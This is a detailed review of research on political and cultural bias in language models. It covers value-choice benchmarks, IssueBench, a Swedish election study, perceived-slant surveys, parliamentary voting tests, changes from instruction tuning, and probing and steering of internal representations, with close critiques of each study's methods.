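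Every model chose the "Nordic Europe" solution most often. It averaged 20.2% of choices, twice the rate expected by chance, and ranked first in all seven subject areas. "Germanic Europe" followed at 12.4%, while "Eastern Europe" and "Middle East and North Africa" each had under 6%. "Sub-Saharan Africa" (11.5%) came slightly ahead of the English-speaking group (11.3%), so a simple preference for the West would not explain the whole ranking.

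OpenAI's o3 wrote all the solutions, in English, from descriptions of each group's values. The models may therefore have preferred o3's idea of Nordic advice, or the most agreeable of the ten sentences. Reviewers checked that each solution would seem reasonable in its culture, which is a weaker test than whether people there would choose it. The order of the solutions probably doesn't explain the preference, since each group's solutions appeared about equally often in every position.

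The models cited two or more of GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions in 87.9% of their explanations. The researchers had invited them to cite the dimensions, so this may not show that they were weighing several values. The same few dimensions also kept appearing: in-group collectivism (loyalty to family or a team) in 38.2% of explanations, performance orientation in 37.1%, future orientation in 35.0% and institutional collectivism in 33.5%. Gender egalitarianism appeared in 5.7% and assertiveness in 5.2%. The abstract's figure of under 3% for these two is their share of the dimensions in all pairings, not the share of explanations that mention them.

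Rahman and Salam compare the mention rates with a chance level of 11%, or one in nine, which assumes that each explanation cites only one dimension. Most cite at least two, so the chance level is about 20% or higher, and the four leading dimensions are less dominant than this comparison suggests.

Models that cited more dimensions in their explanations also didn't necessarily make more varied choices. Claude Sonnet 4 cited several dimensions in 98.6% of its explanations, the highest rate, but also chose the Nordic solution most often (30.6%). Cohere's Command R cited several dimensions less often (78.5%) but spread its choices most evenly. An auditor would therefore rank these two models in opposite orders depending on whether they counted the values mentioned in the text or looked at the range of solutions chosen.

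### Stated values and actions

Several recent studies compare the values a model states with what it recommends or does. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, found substantial gaps between the two in six models, and the gaps varied by value, culture and topic. But the size of such a gap depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow the model to give.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models compared the values in the abstract, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that brought the values into conflict. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings of values correlated at about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side in both tasks, and at about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract task. The correlation probably rose because weak preferences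 no longer counted.

Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave so many that few decisive choices remained. If a model is neutral in 95% of the dilemmas, its ranking of 16 values is based on only 150 choices. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models acted against their stated values.

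Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values models selected for written advice with the values in the advice they wrote. For each of 4,941 scenarios, a model first marked each of Schwartz's values as one the advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. It then wrote the advice, and GPT-4.1 models labelled the values in the text. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the four models tested scored 0.44 to 0.48, compared with about 0.30 for random labels.

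Asking the models to reason first lowered agreement by about 0.04 for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and raised it by 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that writing out reasons before choosing an option also systematically shifted scores on the Political Compass questionnaire.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between values and advice. If a model answered that its advice should encourage benevolence and security but the advice only touched on security, the scoring treated benevolence as neutral and counted a mismatch. A short piece of good advice can't promote every value its writer supports. Rakshit and colleagues also found that GPT-4o often mentioned power or achievement in its reasoning but left it out of the advice. That may be inconsistency, but a consistent adviser could also consider a value and decide against promoting it.

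More specific questions might predict behavior better. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared broad personality questions with questions about the task ahead, such as how carefully the model intended to play a card game. It tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy (going along with others' opinions) and implicit bias. For the first three tasks, specific questions asked in the same conversation correlated with behavior at about 0.40, similar to the figure for people. The most predictive personality traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07.

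However, the models could see their earlier answers during the task, which may have influenced their behavior. In separate conversations, the link between reported intentions and behavior mostly disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias, where behavior was very stable. Unexpectedly, when a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to give more stereotyped answers.

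Specific questions don't always help. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), agreement with a statement poorly predicted how 25 models behaved in scenarios built from that statement. The gap may also arise because human personality terms don't suit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this explanation with five traits derived from models' behavior. It compared models' self-reports with 151 people's ratings of 2,500 writing samples, and the two matched only on verbosity. It also found that language models used as judges could diverge from the human raters, which is a problem for studies that rely on such judges, including the one on written advice.

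### Political scores and news labels

Sakhawat and colleagues tested the link between models' stated political positions and their behavior. After taking the three political quizzes, the 26 models rated 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The researchers compared these ratings with labels from Ground News, a website that combines assessments by three media-monitoring organisations.

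On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points further left than the labels did. Some of this may come from models tending to rate articles near the middle of the scale. The labels average about +0.09, so a model that rated every article 0 would appear to shift left by about 0.09, about a third of the observed shift. The labels also describe outlets rather than articles, so a weather report from a right-wing outlet counts as right-wing.

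The study's claim that models recognise far-left content better than far-right content has very little support. Accuracy was 19% for far-left content and 2% for far-right content, but the far-left figure is based on 78 ratings, from 26 models rating only three articles, while the far-right figure covers about 28 articles.

Sakhawat and colleagues ran three regressions to test whether quiz scores predicted labelling errors, and found no statistically significant relationship. The published averages for the 26 models also show almost no correlation (0.02) between the economic score on the Political Compass and the average shift in the labels. Grok 4, the furthest right of the 26 on economics, shifted articles 0.38 points to the left, while GPT-5-mini, one of the furthest left, shifted them only 0.15 points to the left.

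However, a sample of 26 models is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.02 correlation runs from about −0.37 to +0.41, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.4 nearly half the time. One of the three regressions, which used cultural progressivism to predict the difference in error between far-right and far-left articles, came close to significance (p = 0.066). Its result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a correlation of about −0.66, and it also depends on the three far-left articles.

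The result does make it unlikely that quiz scores strongly determine how models label news. This is not very surprising, because labelling an article requires knowledge of how other people classify the media, which a model could have whatever positions it expresses. *Navigating the digital spectrum* avoids the small-sample problem by giving the same model different political personas. In eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, the persona changed how they labelled hate speech, but its effect was modest compared with the effects of model size and the group targeted.

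## Studies of the texts that chatbots write for users

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for a speech, an essay or a social media post than to ask it to rate 62 statements or label a news article, and a slant in the text it writes could reach everyone who reads it. To study such texts, researchers collect real writing requests, combine them with political issues, have models write the texts, and classify the position each text takes.

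### IssueBench

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) is the most detailed example. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real chatbot conversations. Simple filters reduced these to about 408,000, and GPT-4 picked out 32,100 that touched on politics. They then used software to group similar messages, discarded groups that were spam or very toxic, and took one issue from each of the 212 remaining groups.

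The writing tasks come from the same messages. GPT-4 identified 8,700 requests for help with writing, and four graduate students replaced the subject of each request with a blank. They kept the original spelling, so one template contains the word "poeem". This produced 3,916 distinct templates. Each issue has a neutral version, such as "the legalization of marijuana", and two versions describing it as a good or a bad idea. Combining the 212 issues, three versions and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts, of which the experiments used 636,000.

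Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in November 2024 and July 2025, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 mini and several sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Llama 3.1 70B labelled each text as a refusal or as one of five stances: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, or only against. On 500 texts that people had also labelled, it achieved an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 means every label is correct. Most of its mistakes confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never confused texts in favour with texts against. The choice of classifier matters a lot, since GPT-3.5 scored only 0.40 with the same instructions.

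A model has a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its texts on that issue fall into one category. With neutral prompts, every model had a clear tendency on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, with 67 in favour, 69 neutral and 44 against. Some of these tendencies are uncontroversial, because 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism. But GPT-4o mini also consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, two issues that divide Americans.

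The wording of the issues may explain part of this pattern. The five issues on which GPT-4o mini was most consistently neutral include "the ethics of abortion", "the ethics of genetic engineering" and "the societal impact of AI", which are phrased as topics with more than one side. The five on which it was most positive include "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability", which are hard to argue against. A request about "the ethics of gender-inclusive language" might have produced more balanced texts than one about "the use of gender-inclusive language".

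Models usually followed an instruction to take a side. GPT-4o mini wrote mainly positive texts for 167 of the positively worded issues and mainly negative texts for 197 of the negatively worded ones. The positive prompts include requests to praise crimes and hateful ideologies, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Across all ten models, the more one-sidedly positive the texts about an issue were by default, the less often a negative prompt produced a wholly negative text (correlation −0.58).

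The ten models were very similar. The largest average Jensen–Shannon divergence between any two was below 0.03, out of a maximum of 1. The models differed most on China. Qwen and DeepSeek mostly wrote positively about its political system and were often neutral about its internet restrictions, while the other models were more critical. Lim and Röttger later based their comparison of American and Chinese models on the same method.

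For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the texts with the yes-or-no answers of American voters on the website iSideWith. They scored both from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). The models' scores differed from Democrats' by 0.27 on average and from Republicans' by 0.77, and they were closer to Democrats' on 17 of the 20 issues.

This is fairly strong evidence of a lean on those issues, but the scale gives the same score of 0 to a party whose voters are evenly split and to a model that writes only balanced texts. The visitors to iSideWith also chose to take part, and the 20 issues are not a representative sample of American politics.

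### The Swedish election study

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted IssueBench to Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular online voting guides, added ten of their own, and translated 77 of the IssueBench templates into Swedish. With three framings and six models, this made 148,302 prompts, which they ran in July and August 2026.

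The voting guides also record where each of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties stands, from −2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree). The researchers put each model's texts on the same scale and averaged the gap between each model and each party over the 97 proposals. The table shows the results for the neutral prompts. The Left Party is the furthest left, and the Sweden Democrats are the furthest right.

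| Model | Issues with a clear tendency in favour | Issues with a clear neutral tendency | Distance from Left Party | Distance from Social Democrats | Distance from Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.74 |
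| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents this as a finding that most of the models are centrist. The center-left Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, although Grok was practically as close to the center-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, 97 proposals may be too few to detect a modest difference, so the models may not be equally close to every party.

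The distance measure also makes the result hard to interpret. If a model's position $b$ on a proposal is between −1 and +1, its distance from a party at $p$ is

$$|b - p| = |p| - b \cdot \text{sign}(p)$$

where $\text{sign}(p)$ is +1 if the party agrees with the proposal and −1 if it disagrees. A model that wrote only neutral texts would have $b = 0$ throughout, so its distance from a party would simply be the average strength of that party's positions. It would be closest to whichever party the guides recorded as "agree" or "disagree" most often instead of "completely agree" or "completely disagree", whatever that party's politics. Its distances would all be between 1 and 2, as all the published ones are. The Social Democrats may therefore come out closest partly because their recorded positions are milder.

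Models also came out as politically centrist in different ways. GPT mostly wrote balanced texts. DeepSeek rarely did, but it wrote in favour of both left-wing and right-wing proposals.

The "neutral" prompts may have encouraged this. The paper's example of one is a request for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that follows it will write in favour of the euro. Such prompts probably help explain why no model had a clear tendency against any of the 107 issues.

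Proposals about legal gender show the same problem. On average, the five models other than Grok wrote in favour of introducing a third legal gender, but also in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which is a conservative demand in Sweden. They may have argued for whatever the prompt proposed.

Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
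|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

Grok wrote one-sidedly supportive texts on more issues than any other model, so some of its scores could be high because it argues more readily for the proposal in the prompt. The last row is better evidence of a conservative tendency, because Grok went against the prompt's wording there. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects the pattern to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views, but the study did not test the cause.

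Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts. It had done well on the English texts in IssueBench, but Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking its Swedish labels against those of human coders when they released the paper.

### Asking people to judge the slant

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models. They showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments of their political slant. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, this held for nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents judged Google's Gemini models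 the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

Westwood and colleagues think it is unlikely that respondents saw factual answers as slanted because they disliked the facts, since most of the questions involve trade-offs between values that facts can't settle. The Democrats' judgments support this view, because Democrats have less reason than Republicans to object to a left-leaning answer. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and respondents saw less slant in them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

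The Washington Post based its own test on these questions. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that Gemini gave both left-wing and right-wing positions in more than 90% of its answers. The model behind ChatGPT gave an exclusively right-wing position only once. Even Grok cited left-wing arguments more often than right-wing ones on average. (The Post discloses that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.)

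The Post's test resembles a quick question to a chatbot more than a request for an essay. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a summary of the Post's article, the models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments 80% of the time. This limit makes it harder to cover both sides, though Gemini's results show that it is possible. The test ranks OpenAI and Google in the same order as the American respondents did, but this confirmation is not fully independent because the questions came from the same research group.

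### Voting on parliamentary motions

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* uses real political material but again relies on forced choices. It had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The models were given only the part of each motion that proposes an action and had to answer "for" or "against", though they could also abstain on the Spanish motions. Most of the models were small and old, such as Llama 2 7B, and the most capable was probably GPT-4o mini.

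To place the models on the Chapel Hill map of parties, the researchers used a form of regression to find the combinations of votes that best predict experts' ratings of the parties on economics and culture, then applied the resulting formula to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes, the predictions accounted for 81–97% of the variation between parties.

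In the Netherlands, the models scored near center-left parties on economics. On the cultural axis, they scored about 5 to 6, close to moderate or mildly traditional parties, while the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2. But when the researchers counted how often each model voted the same way as each party, the models agreed most with left-wing and progressive parties and least with the far right. The same votes therefore support describing the models as either "culturally moderate" or "progressive".

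Both calculations have weaknesses. The map formula is based on parties, which vote in consistent patterns. A model whose votes had little to do with ideology could still land near the middle, because its votes would not move it consistently towards either end. Several of the small models were often close to undecided between "for" and "against", so this is a real possibility. Simple agreement can mislead if left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones do, because a model that usually votes "for" will then look left-wing.

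The researchers also attributed each motion to every party in turn, without changing its text. If a model supports 60% of motions with no party named and 50% when they are attributed to the Spanish far-right party Vox, its score for Vox is −10. Most models became less supportive when a motion was attributed to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini's support fell strongly in all three countries. This is better evidence of a slant against those parties than the map is, because it compares responses to the same motions with and without a party named. Still, some of the change could reflect reasonable inference, since a vague motion about "border management" may mean something different coming from Vox than from a socialist party.

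### Values in real conversations

In all of these studies, the researchers decided what to ask. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, instead examined real conversations between users and Claude. The researchers used a language model to identify the values in Claude's replies and organised them into a hierarchy. Some values, such as transparency, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while others depended on the subject. For example, Claude tended to emphasise healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in answers about controversial events.

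This approach captures the replies users receive, including those late in a long conversation, which the template studies leave out. But the researchers can't hold the request constant, so if two models expressed different values, it might be because their users asked for different things. Values such as transparency also have no obvious place on a left–right axis, so the study is little help in judging whether Claude is left-leaning or centrist. It does show why a list of political stances doesn't fully describe a model's tendencies.

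### Why "centrist" and "left-leaning" can both be right

IssueBench and the Swedish study disagree partly because they compare models with different parties. IssueBench uses two American parties, while the Swedish study uses eight parties in a country with higher taxes and a larger welfare state. A model that always defended publicly funded healthcare would be on the left in the United States but in the mainstream in Sweden.

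A chatbot's measured bias also depends on the task. OpenAI's model was the most balanced of the six in Sweden, where it could write several hundred words, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave mostly one-sided answers in the Post's 30-word test. The length limit is a plausible reason, although the language, the questions and possibly the model version also differed. Scoring can also change the result, as it did with the Dutch votes. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, the Swiss study that compares voting-advice questions with referendums, concludes that political bias depends on the instrument.

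Grok is the hardest chatbot to classify because its results differ between studies. Grok 3 mini was almost indistinguishable from other models in IssueBench, and Grok leaned left on average in the Post's test, but Grok 4.3 took conservative positions on several Swedish issues. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left.

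Changes between versions of Grok may explain some of this. But a single version could produce all of these results if it writes right-wing arguments on migration and gender and left-wing arguments on other subjects. Its average would then depend on how many questions the researchers asked about each subject.

### What classifiers and human judges miss

A stance classifier records whether a text supports a proposal, but not which arguments it uses. One essay might support nuclear power because it reduces emissions and another because it lowers electricity bills, and both would get the same label even though they could appeal to different voters. The classifier also doesn't check facts, so an accurate essay and one with invented statistics can get the same label. Because "in favour" has no fixed political direction, researchers have to decide separately whether each proposal is left-wing or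 right-wing, and some, such as adopting the euro, aren't clearly either.

The categories can also hide a strong tendency. If 45% of a model's texts are wholly in favour of a proposal and 45% are mostly in favour, neither category reaches half. Both IssueBench and the Swedish study would record no clear tendency, although 90% of the texts are at least mostly in favour.

People can notice a loaded phrase or a dismissive tone that a five-point stance scale leaves out. But they can only notice a missing argument if they already know it, and what they consider neutral depends on the politics they are used to. When Democrats and Republicans agree on how slanted an answer is, their judgment is more credible among Americans, but it doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or how voters in another country would see it.

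## Where the tendencies arise in training and how models represent them

The slant in a chatbot's essay could come from the text it first learned to predict, from the later training that turned it into an assistant, or from both. Researchers can separate the effects of the two stages when a developer has released both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Some also examine the numbers a model computes between reading a question and answering it. This might show whether a model's economic and cultural positions depend on the same internal features, which is hard to tell from its answers alone.

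### Before and after instruction tuning

Aldahoul and colleagues gave the policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 voter surveys to both versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each version every question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first, and kept the most common answer. They then placed each version on the left–right scale they had derived from the human answers.

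The base models mostly scored within about a point of people who identify with neither party, while the tuned versions scored near strong Democrats. In 2022 the tuned versions clustered around −2.75, compared with −3.06 for the average strong Democrat. In 2024 they ranged from −1.84 to −2.66, compared with −2.53.

| Model family | Leftward shift after tuning, 2022 questions | Leftward shift after tuning, 2024 questions |
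|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it. Llama is better described as a case of amplification, at least on the 2022 questions, because its base version already scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. That is more than half of the tuned model's distance from zero.

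A base model's position near the center is also hard to interpret. The prompt told the models to pretend to be an American voter, so a model that predicts text well might answer like an average voter. Another possibility is that the model's answers have little to do with politics. Reversing the options rules out a model that always picks the first one, and the base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. But a model that answered "support" to everything would pass this check, and it could land near the center if supporting a policy is sometimes the liberal answer and sometimes the conservative one.

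The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned models' answers were more uniform. Because the questions were yes-or-no, this uniformity is not a separate finding from the shift to the left.

A single left–right score also can't show whether tuning moves every axis together. Sakhawat and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3 on their three political quizzes. To get usable answers from the base models, they took the allowed answer to which the model assigned the highest probability.

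| Score | Llama 3 8B, base → tuned | Llama 3 70B, base → tuned | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, Political Compass | −0.62 → −0.99 | −0.49 → −4.24 | Left |
| Economic, SapplyValues | −2.00 → −3.00 | +2.33 → −1.67 | Left |
| Economic, 8Values | 41.0 → 62.2 | 50.6 → 66.0 | Left |
| Social, Political Compass | −4.62 → −1.33 | −4.31 → −2.72 | Less libertarian |
| Authority, SapplyValues | +0.33 → +0.33 | +0.67 → +1.33 | None (8B); less libertarian (70B) |
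| Liberty, 8Values | 58.2 → 46.9 | 56.6 → 51.2 | Less libertarian |
| Culture, SapplyValues | 0.00 → +2.19 | −3.12 → +2.81 | More progressive |
| Culture, 8Values | 42.8 → 59.2 | 57.8 → 57.9 | More progressive (barely for 70B) |
| Internationalism, 8Values | 56.1 → 56.1 | 50.6 → 55.6 | None (8B); more internationalist (70B) |

Tuning moved both models left on economics but made them less libertarian. Across the 26 models in the main sample, however, those further left on the Compass's economic axis are usually also more libertarian. If tuning had strengthened a single underlying lean, it should have made both models more libertarian too. The result is therefore evidence for several tendencies rather than one, provided that the base models' scores are meaningful.

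That is doubtful for economics, where the compass scores of −0.62 and −0.49 are well within the range that random answers produce. The base models' social scores are too far from zero to come from random answers, but a model that tends to disagree with statements could get them if agreeing usually moves the score towards the authoritarian end. Each figure comes from a single set of answers, without error bars.

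Results from two model sizes are enough to show that tuning sometimes moves the axes in different directions, but not how common this is. Both models come from Meta's Llama 3 series, so they are closer to one case than to two independent ones. Even so, tuning moved the 8Values culture score by 16.4 points in the smaller model and by only 0.1 in the larger one. Sakhawat and colleagues chose this pair because it was the only one for which the service they used provided answer probabilities both before and after tuning.

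A larger comparison found little change in values outside politics. Chetvergov and colleagues had 13 pairs of base and tuned models write free-text answers to the STONIC situations and scored the answers for Schwartz's ten values. The largest median change in any value was 0.025, on a scale where the leading value averaged 0.15. No value rose or fell in more than nine of the 13 pairs, which could easily happen by chance when testing ten values. However, the scorer found no values in nearly half of the answers, so it could have missed a real change. The base models gave too few usable ratings to test whether tuning changed how well ratings predict choices.

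### Reading a position from internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Qwen3 8B, for example). Researchers call this list a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something, such as whether a statement is left-wing or right-wing, from a hidden state $h$:

$$P(\text{left-wing} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

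The researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. If $w \cdot h + b$ equals 2 for a statement, the probe assigns an 88% probability that the statement is left-wing. The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a state lies in that direction, the higher this probability.

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of the four axes of 8Values. They say earlier work on linear representations of political perspective by Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used a single left–right scale and about 500 examples, while their own dataset has about 10,000. GPT-4o wrote these examples by arguing each side of an axis, such as equality versus markets, in response to 970 news headlines. In eight open models with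 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best probes classified 92–96% of new statements correctly on average.

The four-axis probes also stayed accurate on statements from the 8Values questionnaire and a media-bias website, while a probe trained on one general left–right axis did worse. This suggests the models represent more than a single left–right distinction. The test isn't fully independent, though, because the definitions GPT-4o used also came from 8Values.

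These probes show that a model can recognise a right-wing statement, which it could do whatever positions it expresses. A probe that predicts the model's own answers is more relevant to its tendencies. Didenko and colleagues trained such probes on four open models, using 60 GYROval scenarios for each axis. The probes correctly predicted 68–97% of the models' choices, but always guessing the more common choice would have been right 52–90% of the time. On the emancipative axis, the probe for Gemma 2 was right 96.7% of the time, which beat that baseline by only four scenarios. On the secular axis, the probe for T-Lite beat the baseline by 40 percentage points.

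The researchers reported the best of 36 or 42 layers for each probe, which makes the smaller margins look larger than they are. A more basic problem is that the scored pole is usually the second option in GYROval, so a probe that predicts the "secular" choice may only be detecting that the model is about to pick the second option.

Probe accuracy also depends on when the probe is applied. Chetvergov and colleagues applied probes to hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and to hidden states from the answer. For instruction-tuned models, the median correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.81 before the answer and 0.87 during it. For choices between two responses, accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, with 50% expected by chance. Only the earlier figures measure how well probes predict what the model will do, since the later hidden states already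 contain the answer.

The researchers also tested whether a probe trained on one collection of situations worked on the others. Probes for ratings worked, but probes for choices did slightly worse than probes trained on shuffled labels, even though the models' ratings predicted their choices in all four collections. A model can therefore behave consistently across situations even when a linear probe can't find a shared direction.

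### Changing a position by steering

A successful probe leaves open whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. Researchers test this by changing the hidden state as the model runs, a technique called activation steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the hidden states for two opposed versions of the same text, such as a secular and a traditional response to one situation. The direction $v$ is the average of $h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$ over all pairs, and $\alpha$ sets how much of $v$ is added to the model's hidden state. If one entry of the hidden state averages 0.8 for secular responses and 0.2 for traditional ones, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ adds 0.3 to that entry.

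Gurgurov and colleagues applied a version of this method to the open models they had tested in 14 languages. Without retraining the models, they changed the output of selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. This shifted the models' Political Compass answers towards the chosen ideology in multiple languages, and did so consistently across paraphrases of the statements. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Mistral 7B focused on the harms of inherited wealth when steered left and defended inheritance when steered right.

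Didenko and colleagues steered models with the directions from GYROval, which reversed 50–100% of a model's choices, depending on the model and axis. They take this as evidence that the directions cause the choices, but the layer where steering worked best suggests that the directions may simply mean "pick the other option". In three of the four models, that layer was at or near the first, before the model had done much to combine the words of the scenario. A direction for secular values should depend on what the options say.

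Transferring directions between models raises a similar doubt. T-Lite's secular direction was almost perpendicular to Qwen3's, with a cosine similarity of 0.006 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet adding T-Lite's direction to Qwen3 reversed all nine choices on which the models had disagreed. Each choice had only two options, so any disturbance that changed Qwen3's answer would make it match T-Lite's. The reversals therefore don't show that the models share a representation of secular values. The researchers also did not test the directions on their 40 control scenarios. Repeating the experiment with the options in both orders, and with random directions of the same size, would show how much of the effect is specific to values.

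### Whether moving one tendency moves another

If a model represents secularism and self-expression separately, steering it along one axis should not move it along the other. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, by Trung Duc Anh Dang, Tung Kieu and Sarah Masud, tests this. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. They used half of the dilemmas to find a steering direction for each axis and the other half to measure the effect of steering on three small open models. They randomised which option came first, so a preference for the second option is less of a concern than in GYROval.

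They summarise the side effects with an entanglement ratio:

$$E = \frac{|\text{change on the other axis}|}{|\text{change on the intended axis}|}$$

If a push for secular values moves a model 0.50 units on the secular axis and 0.36 on the self-expression axis, $E$ is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. An $E$ of 0 would mean the push did not move the model on the self-expression axis.

| Model | All dilemmas | Family | Legal | Workplace | All dilemmas, with a country profile in the prompt |
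|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Every model moved about three-quarters as far on the other axis as on the intended one. Adding a detailed profile of a person from the target country reduced this unintended movement for Llama, although the estimate is imprecise (standard deviation 0.19). Effects can also differ between situations. In Qwen, the same intervention moved workplace and legal answers in opposite directions, which partly canceled out in the overall figures.

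Dang and colleagues note that the two axes are also correlated in human data (0.474 across countries) and suggest that the models mirror this, but the comparison is loose. With both axes on the same scale, a correlation of 0.474 would mean that a country one unit higher on one axis is on average about half a unit higher on the other, so the axes would be more entangled in the models than across countries. The ratio also doesn't account for the direction of the side effect, and random movement on the other axis can only increase the ratio.

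The ten questions may explain some of the overlap. The question on homosexuality counts towards self-expression and the one on abortion towards secularism, but people's views on the two often go together. A direction for tolerance in sexual and family matters would therefore shift a model's scores on both axes. Repeating the analysis without these two questions would be a simple way to check this.

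The side effects may also extend beyond values. With steering and country prompts combined, Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 60.8% to as low as 53.0%. Qwen's fell from 73.4% to 70.0%, and Llama's changed less.

Hu and colleagues found more separation between political axes in Llama 3 8B, at least in the later layers. The directions for economic equality and for authority, which are on opposite sides of the usual left–right divide, had a similarity of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. The researchers interpret this as the model gradually separating concepts that its earlier layers mix together. But these directions came from the least accurate of their three methods, which finds the largest source of variation between statements. At layer 8, that source might be nonpolitical, such as writing style.

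The two studies may be compatible. Dang and colleagues steered layers in the first half or middle of each model, where directions could still overlap. Even perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent effects, because later layers can mix them again. The studies also used different axes and models, so this explanation is tentative.

Further training can also move several tendencies at once. Training on right-coded data shifted both of GPT-4.1's Political Compass scores, though the data may have carried cues about both axes. A cleaner test would be to train a model on tax policy alone, with no cultural content, and measure its positions on religion and policing. Instruction tuning moved Llama 3 left on economics and towards authority on liberty, so any link between the two axes is probably not rigid.

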